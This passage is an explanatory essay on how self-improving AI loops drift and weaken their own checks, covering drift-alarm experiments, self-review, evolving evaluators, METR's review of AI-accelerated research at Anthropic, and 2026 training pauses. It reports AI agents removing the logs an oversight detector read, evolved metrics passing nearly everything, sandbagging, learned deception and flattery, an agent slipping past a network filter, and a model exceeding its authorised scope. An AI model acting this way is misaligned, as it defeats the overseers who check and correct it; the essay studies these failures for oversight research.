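Programmers met the same problem in evolutionary algorithms, which search for solutions by randomly changing candidates and keeping the better ones. In a self-adaptive algorithm, each candidate carries its own mutation rate and passes it on, so the search should tune itself. *Effective Mutation Rate Adaptation through Group Elite Selection* (2022) reports that these rates have often decayed until they vanished. As a result, the search converges prematurely, settling on a mediocre solution when better ones exist.

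Suppose two families of candidates start with equal numbers, but only one mutates. Its mutations spoil 30% of its offspring in each round and produce a valuable improvement on average once in 100 rounds. Without an improvement, it shrinks to about 3% of the other family's size after ten rounds. It will probably disappear before finding one, although it would have been far more useful over 1,000 rounds.

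The decay is not inevitable. *Self-adaptation of Mutation Rates in Non-elitist Populations* (2016) proved that self-adaptation can control mutation rates and make a search exponentially faster in algorithms that do not automatically keep the best candidate. *Theory of Parameter Control for Discrete Black-Box Optimization* (2018) explains that candidates could inherit one of two mutation rates. On a specially constructed problem, either rate alone, or a random mixture of both, would very probably take exponentially long, but self-adaptation solved it in a manageable time. In a later, less artificial example, self-adaptation performed about as well as an algorithm that adjusted the rate by an explicit rule.

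Changing conditions can also keep variation useful. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations of protein evolution in which selection favoured larger changes when the environment shifted faster or further. But Clune and colleagues found that periodic changes did not help their populations in the original, rugged setting, so a changing environment is not a dependable remedy. They suggest that on complex problems, a high mutation rate fixed by the programmer will often do better than one the search can adjust, though the right rate will vary by problem.

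### What carries over to AI loops

By analogy, the mutation rate of an AI loop is the amount of change it proposes per unit of time. The most useful parallel is that selection for short-term results can act on an inherited regulator. If SICA's overseer added 50 cents to the cost of each problem, SICA's formula would lower the score by 0.0125, as much as failing an extra 2.5% of problems. A version that dropped the overseer with no measurable loss would therefore rank higher. Even without such a saving, a weaker check could spread by hitchhiking if it happened to arise in a version with a much better editing tool.

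Unlike asexual bacteria, software designers can separate the two changes. They could test the new tool with the old check and reject only the weaker check. This becomes harder when one update rewrites many interdependent parts.

The Avida results also apply to a loop that can tighten its own gate. A gate that rejected every change that lowered the score would protect the current score, but it would also prevent the loop from reaching improvements that require a temporary loss. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps weaker versions in an archive, which helps it avoid this problem.

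Eigen's threshold doesn't give a safe rate of change for self-improving AI systems, because its formula assumes that mutations occur regardless of their effects. A language model proposes edits for a purpose, so its edits may be useful much more often than random changes would be. An AI system can also read its own checks and deliberately edit them, so damage to a regulator need not be accidental.

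Reproductive fitness also differs from a proxy chosen by a designer. A hypermutator that outcompetes its rivals has not failed at anything, since nobody set the bacteria a goal that their reproduction was supposed to measure. When lost repair harms bacteria, they reproduce less, so selection acts against the harm. The LTEE population recovered part of its accuracy this way. In an AI loop, a weaker check might let through insecure code that no test covers, and selection on the score would then do nothing to restore the check.

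## What experiments on self-improving AI systems show

Researchers can directly study how self-improving AI loops drift and whether they weaken their own checks, because working loops finish in days or weeks and can record every change they accept.

Experiments can show different things depending on whether the system could change the check it had to pass. If the check stayed fixed, as in most published experiments, any drift came from what the check failed to measure. If the system could change the check, a rising score may mean that the system improved or that the check became easier to pass.

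### SAHOO and its drift alarm

In *SAHOO* (March 2026), Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues tested an automatic limit on drift. They used Qwen3-8B, a small language model, on 189 tasks, with 63 each from HumanEval (short Python programs), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The model answers a task, and the system scores the answer against a reference solution and a list of constraints. The system then puts the results into a prompt that asks the model for a better answer. This continues for up to 20 cycles.

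The loop is meant to stop early if quality barely changes for three cycles, if earlier gains seem likely to be lost, if an answer satisfies none of its constraints, or if a drift index passes a threshold. The index compares the latest answers with the first ones:

index = 0.38 × change in meaning + 0.29 × change in the spread of answers + 0.21 × change in structure + 0.12 × change in vocabulary

Structure includes features such as length and number of lines. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the threshold, 0.44, using human judgements of drift in a small calibration set. They give the size of this set as 18 tasks in one place and six in another.

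| | Code | Mathematics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality at the start | 0.672 | 0.689 | 0.678 |
| Quality at the end | 0.795 | 0.805 | 0.704 |
| Average drift index | 0.320 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| Constraint violations | 0 | 0 | 170 |

The constraints on code covered valid syntax, permitted imports and hard-coded answers, all of which a program can check fairly reliably. Truthfulness is harder to specify, and it had the smallest gain and all of the violations, including 91 cases of fabrication and 48 of overconfidence.

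The index measures change, which may be good or bad. Suppose the model replaces a faulty program with a correct one that looks quite different. If the four changes are 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the index is 0.35. If the model instead adds the word "not" to a correct medical answer, and the changes are 0.02, 0.05, 0 and 0.05, the index is only 0.03, although this edit is the harmful one. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that if the first answers are already misaligned, the index measures distance from a bad starting point.

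Some tasks may have exceeded the 0.44 threshold even though the average was below it. For code, the standard deviation was 0.120, which put the threshold exactly one standard deviation above the average. If the values followed a normal distribution, about one code task in six and nearly one truthfulness task in four would have exceeded the threshold.

Some of the figures that Sahoo and colleagues report contradict one another. They give the share of tasks that converged as 27.5%, 91.0% and 91.5% (173 of 189). Their total of 3,780 cycles is exactly 20 per task, yet they say the tasks that converged took eight or nine cycles on average. They also report 117 losses of earlier gains in a single task, which could have run for only 20 cycles. The evidence on how the loop behaves over time is therefore weaker than the evidence that quality rose.

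The same caution applies to Sahoo and colleagues' estimate of efficiency, which is the gain in quality divided by the drift index. They report 0.60 for truthfulness, but dividing the average gain of 0.026 by the average index of 0.354 gives 0.07. An average of ratios can differ from a ratio of averages, but this gap is large. They conclude that early cycles are the most efficient and suggest stopping after five to seven cycles.

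Sahoo and colleagues argue that a loop without safeguards would probably drift more, but they did not run one for comparison. The index levelled off after three to five cycles, but this might have happened even without the alarm, as the model ran out of things to change. They could have tested this by running the same tasks with an alarm that recorded drift but could not stop the loop.

SAHOO also works at the mildest level of self-improvement. Its notation treats each cycle as producing a new model, but the procedure it describes uses prompts to revise answers. SAHOO does not show whether a constraint survives when an agent rewrites its tools or its improvement procedure. A loop that worked on unsolved problems would also lack the reference solutions. Sahoo and colleagues did not vary the rate of change.

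### When the model judges its own work

Without reference solutions, a self-improvement loop often relies on a language model to judge its output. *When AI reviews its own code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) studies this in code models that repeatedly train on material they helped to produce. Pu and colleagues report that acceptance scores in the model-generated reviews rose while the code's correctness, measured externally, fell.

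This is proxy drift in a system that updates its own weights. It has the same general shape as the overoptimisation curves for reward models, but here the misleading score came from a model's code reviews.

An invented example shows how a model's reviews of its own work can stop being informative. Suppose a model reviews its own programs, of which 60% are correct, 20% have faults it can recognise and 20% have faults it can't. It accepts 80% of the programs, and three-quarters of those are correct. If the model trains on the accepted programs and learns to reproduce the same mixture, correctness rises to 75% and approval rises to 100%. If the faults it can't recognise later became more common, the approval rate would still be 100%.

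Using two models does not necessarily solve the problem. Pu and colleagues describe systems in which one component sets tasks and another solves them, and the two increasingly agree on wrong answers. Their agreement is useful evidence that an answer is correct only when they make different mistakes.

More studies have examined models that revise a single answer without changing their weights. Chen and colleagues cite an influential finding that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make correct answers worse. Self-correction is somewhat useful when the model can check its answer against an explicit constraint, such as a word limit. Chen and colleagues also describe a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology. It produced smaller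 and less consistent gains in how well the translation conveyed the original.

Coding experiments give similar results. *Adversarial Review* (2026) had a separate reviewer check a program before the original model edited it once. On LiveCodeBench, 77% of the final programs passed with one reviewer and 75% with two. Neither pass rate differed from the rate without revision by more than noise. A reviewer might approve everything without checking, or list minor complaints and miss the real fault.

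How much a program improves under review depends partly on the reviewer's ability. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which models improved their own programs only modestly because they gave themselves poor feedback. In that study, the gains were largest when a stronger model repaired a weaker model's work, and human debugging was much more useful than the models' own feedback.

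In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a model reviewed work better when it saw only the finished version in a new session than when it reviewed the work repeatedly in the session that produced it. The earlier conversation seems to anchor the model's judgement. Using a new session is an easy way to improve reviews, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

Running programs gives better evidence if the tests are sound. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, found that most revision loops without a test or similar gate either lost correctness or did not measure it. RefleXGen, which uses a memory of past repairs, lowered one model's pass rate from 86.7% to 69.8%. When a model writes its own tests, it can build its misunderstandings into them. The tests generated by Reflexion, another revision method, had a false-positive rate of 16.3% on one set of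 Python problems.

Most of these coding studies involve only a few revisions, and the result of one task does not affect the next, so they are weak evidence about accumulated drift. They do show that a model's approval of its own work is a poor basis for accepting permanent updates.

### What fixed tests miss

Even tests the system cannot edit may detect few of its changes. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, a method that searches for small, effective test suites. The existing tests for mini-swe-agent, a coding agent, rejected 25.3% of revisions that changed the agent's behaviour. TeSearch's suites rejected 59.9%, and wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left the agent's behaviour unchanged.

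If such revisions pass or fail independently, three in a row would all pass the existing tests 42% of the time and the new tests 6% of the time. These figures indicate how much behaviour can change without a test failing, but they aren't rates of drift, because a change in behaviour isn't necessarily harmful. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* cites audits of open-source agent projects in which automated tests covered fewer than half of the lines and branches in the code that handles the language model.

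A score can rise even when the system has not improved. An agent that solves a problem 30% of the time has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A self-improvement loop that gives later versions more attempts may therefore appear to have produced a better agent. Pu and colleagues report that the advantage of evolving agent programs over a simple search can disappear when both get the same feedback and computing budget. Trace Evolution Bench scores an unchanged agent repeatedly to measure how much of an apparent gain is just variation between tests.

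These problems affect how much we can conclude from the successful systems. A later version of SICA scored better on the chosen problems, but Robeyns and colleagues did not run a comparison in which the original agent proposed every edit. The result therefore does not isolate the benefit of letting improved versions make further improvements.

### When the system can reach its check

The Darwin Gödel Machine paper, which kept its benchmark out of its agents' reach, also reports a separate experiment on tool hallucination, which is when an agent claims to have used a tool, such as a test program, without doing so. A detector hidden from the agent checked the agent's logs for this behaviour.

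Pu and colleagues report that one version of the agent removed the logging the detector needed, without correcting the behaviour. The detector's code was intact, but the logging code that supplied its evidence was part of the agent. An engine that could loosen the belt turning its governor's spindle could likewise disable the governor without altering it.

This was observed in only one version, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how often. The failure doesn't require an intention to deceive, because if removing the logs improves a version's score, selection will favour that version whatever led it to make the edit. Protection for a check therefore has to cover the records the check reads. Pu and colleagues cite audits that look for tampering throughout the loop, including how the loop runs tests, selects versions, records results and passes changes to successors.

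Some systems let the evaluator change by design. *Who Grades the Grader?* (2026), by a different group from the Darwin Gödel Machine's, studied agents whose skills and evaluation metrics evolved together. Fixed references, called anchors, held the metrics to a standard. Pu and colleagues report that when these were removed, a metric for generated reports came to pass almost every case, while a separate score for the agent's skills improved. A gate that used the report metric would have accepted nearly every proposal, good or bad.

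The researchers removed the protection, so the result does not imply that every evolving metric will fail. There is also evidence that keeping an evaluator fixed can reduce performance. *Verify by Doing* (2026) describes an agent and an evaluator that develop together without external feedback, while the requirements of each task stay the same. Freezing the evaluator's instructions, rubrics and skills lowered the average score on AutomationBench, one of the test sets, by 1.6 percentage points. Preventing the evaluator from making new inspections lowered it by 2.7 points. Both changes also lowered average performance on the other test sets.

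A plausible reason for these modest differences is that as an agent changes, it produces new kinds of work and new mistakes, which an old checklist may not cover.

*SkillCoach* (2026) tested an evolving evaluator against a human standard. Its system rewrote the rubric used to judge whether agents had chosen suitable skills and followed the necessary steps. People separately listed the key points a good rubric should contain. The revised rubric covered 83.70% of these points, compared with 71.56% for the original, and also improved on three other measures of quality. Because the human list stayed fixed while the rubric changed, this is good evidence that the revised rubric was a better check on the agents.

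*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) tests the evaluators in its self-improvement loop on a protected set of examples whose correct labels come from people or objective results. Each evaluator stays fixed for a period called an epoch. At the end of the epoch, a possible replacement takes over only if it does better than the current evaluator on that set.

The system then erases scores that depended on the old evaluator. Otherwise, an agent scored under an easier standard could outrank a better one scored later. Rescoring everything after every evaluation could take about 500,000 rescorings over 1,000 evaluations, so the system concentrates on versions that the search revisits.

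In these studies, evolving evaluators improved when a stable anchor limited what counted as an improvement. In *SkillCoach* the human reference was used to measure the result, while in the Red Queen design it is also used to decide which evaluator may take over. The studies used different tasks and methods, so comparing them cannot show that anchors caused the difference. The failure in *Who Grades the Grader?* is more direct evidence, because the researchers removed the anchors within one system. A fixed reference can still be incomplete, and repeated selection on the same examples could eventually make it less reliable.

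### A fault that outlived its cause

A check can also fail to remove a fault that entered the system earlier. Hyperagents, a system whose meta agent can also edit itself, is useful for studying this. In the original work, the main run lasted 100 iterations and used roughly 33 million tokens (pieces of text a model reads or writes) on self-editing, excluding evaluation. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a version whose meta agent could not change.

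In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) used the released Hyperagents code with its normal internal prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had tried three other models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, but these produced only empty or broken edits.

Pu and colleagues describe a deliberate security test in which the meta agent gave the task agent a standing instruction to skip HTTPS certificate verification, the check that helps a program confirm it has reached the genuine website. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks they had not seen before.

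The researchers then continued the evolution on clean tasks, and the insecure instruction remained. In another test, they used a benchmark that penalised the fault, and the loop removed it.

The difference makes sense if the clean benchmark did not test certificate verification. An agent with the instruction could then score as highly as one without it, so selection would not favour removing it. If, for example, each update had a 1% chance of accidentally deleting the instruction, the instruction would have a 61% chance of surviving 50 updates. If the benchmark penalised insecure code, a version that dropped the instruction would immediately score higher than one that kept it.

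The title of Roesner and Kohno's paper refers to a lecture by the computer scientist Ken Thompson. Thompson showed that a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, could pass a hidden fault to later compilers even after someone had removed it from the source code. In Hyperagents, the fault was visible as an instruction, but removing its original cause was also not enough.

Roesner and Kohno introduced the fault on purpose, so their result provides little evidence of how often such faults arise naturally. Pu and colleagues point out that the documented change was in the task agent's instructions, which does not show that the improvement procedure was corrupted. The finding that the fault persisted is more general, because selection would also fail to remove a fault that arose by chance if no test penalised it.

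Roesner and Kohno found an accidental leak of the answer key in Hyperagents and had to address it in their experiments. A leak like this can let an agent raise its score by finding answers instead of solving problems, even if the agent cannot alter the scoring program. Finding the leak does not by itself show that earlier gains depended on it.

Faults are harder to remove once a system has copied them. Pu and colleagues describe a study in which a harmful skill remained after the researchers deleted the record from which the agent had derived it. An archive of earlier versions can also preserve faults. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* warns that if designers tighten their safety rules during a run, old scores no longer reflect the current standard. An unsafe version can then keep its high rank and become the parent of new ones, unless the system tests it again.

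### Safety decline in agents that learn

A self-improving AI system can become less safe even when no one attacks it or plants a fault in it. Pu and colleagues bring together several experiments on agents that keep information from earlier tasks or update their weights.

Zhao and colleagues studied a web-browsing agent based on GPT-4o over 106 steps. They kept the model's weights and the tests fixed and varied the experience stored in the agent's memory. Memories of carrying out harmless tasks made the agent more likely to take unsafe actions. Memories of refusing requests made unsafe actions less likely, but also made the agent refuse more legitimate requests.

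The harmless memories contained no bad instructions. A likely explanation is that they taught the agent to complete requests, and that it applied this lesson to requests it should have refused. A loop that scored only successful tasks could favour this behaviour.

Changes to weights can have a similar effect. In a 2024 experiment, Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B on harmless data. They tested the models before and after training on the same 330 prompts, which covered 11 prohibited categories, and scored the responses by the same rule. After a single pass through the training data, the models complied with more harmful requests. The experiment shows that one ordinary update can weaken behaviour it was not meant to change, although it did not involve a self-improvement loop.

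Shao and colleagues found that some systems became less safe as they updated their own models, memories, tools or workflows. SEABench, a benchmark for self-evolving agents, measured safety as the agents' harnesses evolved under stress tests. In some cases, task performance improved but later behaviour became less safe.

In a simulated bidding competition, a single step of evolution favoured deceptive strategies that also worked in other situations. In tests of personal assistants, agents that stored users' claims became more likely to agree with them in later conversations, even when the claims were wrong. A task score based on profit or approval might not reveal these problems, and might even reward them, because deception can be profitable and users may prefer agreement.

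Training loops can also increase unfairness. In one experiment, researchers trained models on generated images of faces over ten generations. The generator, labelling procedure and test set stayed fixed, but differences in accuracy between racial and age groups grew. The researchers saw this because they measured each group separately. A single average score might have hidden it.

AI systems can improve themselves without becoming less safe. Pu and colleagues describe ReSI, a method that selects the proposal with the largest safety gain, provided the model still follows instructions and helps with harmless requests. They put four models through one to three accepted rounds and tested them against familiar and new attack methods. Another method, SIGMA, improved safety on its tests after one round while preserving general ability.

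The safety-focused methods measured the quality they were trying to preserve, whereas many task-focused loops did not. However, they were tested for only one to three rounds, so the results don't show whether the models would eventually learn to score well on safety without becoming safer.

### How long the experiments ran

The lengths of these experiments are hard to compare, because an iteration can mean anything from revising one answer to testing a new version of an agent.

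| Study | What changed | Length | How the researchers judged results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahoo and colleagues | Individual answers | Up to 20 cycles | Reference solutions and constraint checks |
| Robeyns and colleagues (SICA) | Agent code and prompts | 15 self-edits | Benchmark tests, cost and time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agent code | 80 iterations | Benchmark tests |
| Hyperagents | Task agent and meta agent | 100 iterations | Fixed task evaluations |
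| Zhao and colleagues | Stored experience | 106 steps | Fixed web-task and safety tests |
| ReSI | Model behaviour through safety training | 1 to 3 accepted rounds | Safety, helpfulness and attack tests |

Even the longer runs cannot rule out slow drift, because 100 updates may be too few for a rare harmful change to appear.

None of these experiments directly tests acceleration, where a system changes itself faster while the speed of checking stays the same. SAHOO ran for more cycles than SICA, but this does not make it faster, and the two systems changed different things. *Verify by Doing* compared fixed and evolving evaluators, and Roesner and Kohno compared benchmarks.

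A suitable experiment could give identical copies of an agent the same tasks, computing budget and independent tests, much as Pu and colleagues recommend for comparing improvement procedures. One group could make 10 or 11 updates before each check, while the other made 1 before the first check, then 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 before the later ones. Both groups would make 63 updates and face six checks, but only the second would speed up relative to its checks.

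The researchers would need to keep the average size of an update similar in both groups. They could then compare the gap between the proxy and the independent tests, and how many faulty updates each group made before a check caught them. Repeating the experiment with larger updates would separate the effects of speed and size. A third group with no correction after the checks would show how much drift the constraint had prevented, a comparison SAHOO lacked.

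## What a constraint held outside the loop adds and costs

The independent tests in such an experiment would be worth little if the agents could edit them. This is the main argument for an external constraint. If the constraint also lies outside the part of the system that can be edited, no sequence of updates can rewrite it, whether the updates come from planning, random variation or mistakes. A limit meant to survive self-modification should therefore be kept where the system cannot change it.

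The protection has to cover the test's inputs as well as the test itself. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's experiment on tool hallucination, the agent could not reach the detector but could remove the logs that the detector read. Someone outside the loop also needs the power to act on the result. Watt's governor both measures the engine's speed and moves the steam valve. An evaluator who can only measure a system and publish the result depends on someone else to stop it.

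### What outsiders can supply

A loop can still learn to pass a protected test, so much of the benefit of outside correction comes from new information.

Some of this information is fresh human data. If a model approves all of its own programs but only 75% are correct, people who check 100 of them should find about 25 with faults. The designers can use the faulty programs to retrain the model's reviewer.

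An outside evaluator can also run longer or larger tests than would be practical at every update of the loop. A longer time limit exposes the losses in Moser and colleagues' example of the timed agent, and a larger sample exposes small declines. Suppose an agent solves about half of its tasks. On 60 tasks, the most the Darwin Gödel Machine used to test a new version, the measured success rate has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. On 6,000 tasks the standard error is 0.65 points. The larger test would clearly show a real decline of 3 points, which the smaller test could not distinguish from chance.

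Held-out tasks can show whether an improvement carries over to new work, but they become less reliable for this as their results begin to influence selection. An outside reviewer who gives one pass-or-fail verdict a week reveals at most 52 bits of information about the tasks in a year, whereas a gate that judged ten updates a day could reveal 3,650. One advantage of a slow check is therefore that the loop takes longer to learn how to pass it.

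Closer scrutiny can also reveal that some apparent successes were not genuine. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of them illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

Human judgement matters most for qualities that are hard to score. In research quoted in Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, METR found that AI agents from early 2025 often wrote code that worked but that people could not easily use as it stood, because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality. Current agents are much more capable, but an automatic score that checks only whether a program works would still miss such problems.

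### A one-week review at two speeds

If an outside review takes a week, a loop that updates once a week makes one update before the result arrives, while a loop that updates ten times a day makes 70.

| | One update a week | Ten updates a day |
|---|---|---|
| Updates made during one review | 1 | 70 |
| Share of updates that reviewers see if they can inspect one a week | 100% | 1.4% |
| Limit on the gain in the step-by-step model of a regulator | 1 | 0.022 |
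| Pace of the loop if every update waits for its review | One a week | One a week |

Waiting for each review would make the faster loop 70 times slower. If the loop doesn't wait and the review finds a fault, the designers can either return to the version before the fault, which could discard a week of work, or repair the current version, which may leave in place changes that later updates built on the fault.

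If the fault persists once it has entered the system, the designers can find which of the 70 updates caused it in at most seven tests. They test the middle version, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. The search takes less than a day with an automatic test that runs for an hour, but seven weeks if each test needs its own week of human review. In those seven weeks, the loop makes another 490 updates.

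Reviewers can find an inherited fault by examining the current version instead of every update, because that version carries the fault whichever update introduced it. However, they see only a sample of what the version does. If the fault appears in one task in 1,000, a review of 200 tasks has an 18% chance of including an example. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 3,000 tasks.

Outside measures are also proxies. If reviewers read only an agent's summary of its changes, and the loop keeps the versions they approve, selection will favour good summaries. The reviewers can ask for the code as well, but they will still notice some faults more readily than others.

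The system may also learn to predict the review. METR's *Featured Research* lists a dataset of behaviours that threaten evaluations, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. An agent that recognised reviews and behaved well only during them would pass every time. Reviewers can make recognition harder by varying the tasks and the timing, but a later version might learn from the record each review leaves.

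### The current pace of AI development

How much these delays matter depends on how quickly developers improve their systems. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied internal data from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute, and staff surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews.

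METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. In its main published measurement, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

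Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 in the technical documentation for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

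The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* describes AI models working mainly as research assistants, with human researchers in control. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon.

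In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind this estimate, so an independent check would be valuable.

Unlike a fully autonomous loop, Anthropic's development process still has people who decide whether to accept changes, but this doesn't ensure they examine each one carefully. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that when a model arrives sooner, they have less time to do so.

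If progress has doubled in speed, an 11-week review now spans as much progress as 22 weeks did before. Across METR's estimated range for the speedup, the equivalent is 14 to 33 weeks.

### Disputes over METR's evidence

The public cannot check much of the reasoning behind these estimates. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR considered most informative. Brinsa (2026) objects in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the public got the conclusion without the evidence. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

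Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that explaining exactly what drives the acceleration could help other developers go faster. The trade-off is real, but Anthropic also has a commercial interest in secrecy, as McCandlish acknowledges. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that the US Congress should request the full report and subpoena it, which would let another outside body examine the evidence without making it public.

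METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, but AI companies give it access to models and the tokens to run them. It also depends on their cooperation for internal data. A company that disliked its findings could offer less access next time unless a law or contract prevented this.

The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement in messier work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional. However, METR warns, according to Infobae, that its estimate could prove too low if Anthropic automates more of its research and progress speeds up further.

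Estimates of individual productivity are less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said the newest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company equally. In a separate METR survey of 349 technical workers, the median self-reported change in the value of their work was a factor of between 1.4 and 2.

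Controlled experiments are getting harder to run. In a 2026 update on its productivity research, METR described developers who avoided submitting tasks they might have to do without AI. AI probably helps a great deal with those tasks, so leaving them out would make the measured benefit too small.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must nevertheless be working much faster. She works at METR but did not take part in the Anthropic study or see the unredacted version. In her model, a system's capability depends on training compute and software efficiency, so if growth in compute hasn't sped up, software has to provide all of the extra progress. For example, if software had supplied half of the earlier growth, it would have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

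Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software. She assumes that human labour and computing power for experiments contribute about equally to finding improvements. Under this assumption, progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. The range of 2 to 3 therefore becomes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises the estimate to about 10.

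This is close to the figure of 12 from the staff polls, but the agreement is only modest support because the polls are weak and the calculation relies heavily on assumptions. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study, and it is not confident in that assessment.

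### What the reviews found, and when

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to safety measures as its models improve, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all activity inside its AI development.

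In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market launch that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra interprets METR's evidence as showing that Anthropic has already met it.

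In May 2026, METR had also judged that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated research. METR thought that a staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions, and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. In both cases, an outside reviewer with access to the evidence identified weaknesses in the company's assessment.

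These findings took time to reach the public.

| Work by METR | End of the period it covers | Publication | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment of risks at four AI developers | 16 March 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 64 days |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report | 15 July 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 113 days |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic | 29 October 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 7 days |

The first row refers to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. The short gap in the last row leaves out the 11 weeks METR spent on the assessment.

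The Indian Express reports that Anthropic completed one unreleased model in August–September and another in September–October, so it had trained two newer models by the time METR published its verdict on the July ones. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that even the month between the July coverage date and the August publication now seems long, though it would have seemed fine a year earlier.

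Governments' main sources of advice have a similar problem. The first International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, and its leaders published an early update within the year. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year could no longer keep up with the field. Publishing more often shortens the delay, but people still have to gather and assess the evidence each time.

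### Pauses and embedded evaluators in 2026

Developers can also pause the loop to give slow checks time to catch up. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked another company's systems. OpenAI then paused part of its training of new models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

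OpenAI soon had to stop again when, according to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI ended that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Later in September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

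These decisions show that people could still notice dangerous behaviour and stop the work. They are weaker evidence that a pause fixes the cause of that behaviour, since the agent got past the filter about three weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest run. METR still put Anthropic's pace at about double in October, but its estimate is too imprecise to show whether a few weeks of partial pause changed that pace.

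The pauses were imposed from outside the AI systems, but each company still decided when to stop, how much to stop and when to start again, and each would bear the commercial cost of a longer delay. A regulator's requirement would take those decisions away from the companies, though the regulator would need good information to make them well.

Embedded evaluators could supply some of that information sooner. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of improvement and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. Altman supported giving the evaluators access similar to an employee's. With that access, they could examine a model during training instead of assembling evidence about it months later.

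McCandlish says the METR study began well before the commitment and is separate from it, so it does not test this arrangement. He does consider it a good illustration of why evaluators are useful, and it shows what access to unreleased models can add. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had hardly changed apart from a single jump. The unreleased models make that view hard to defend.

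Even with closer access, evaluators would see only a sample and use imperfect measures, and access alone would not let them stop a training run. They might also come to share the assumptions of the people they work beside, a risk that a company could reduce by rotating them.

### Whether outside constraints can work alone

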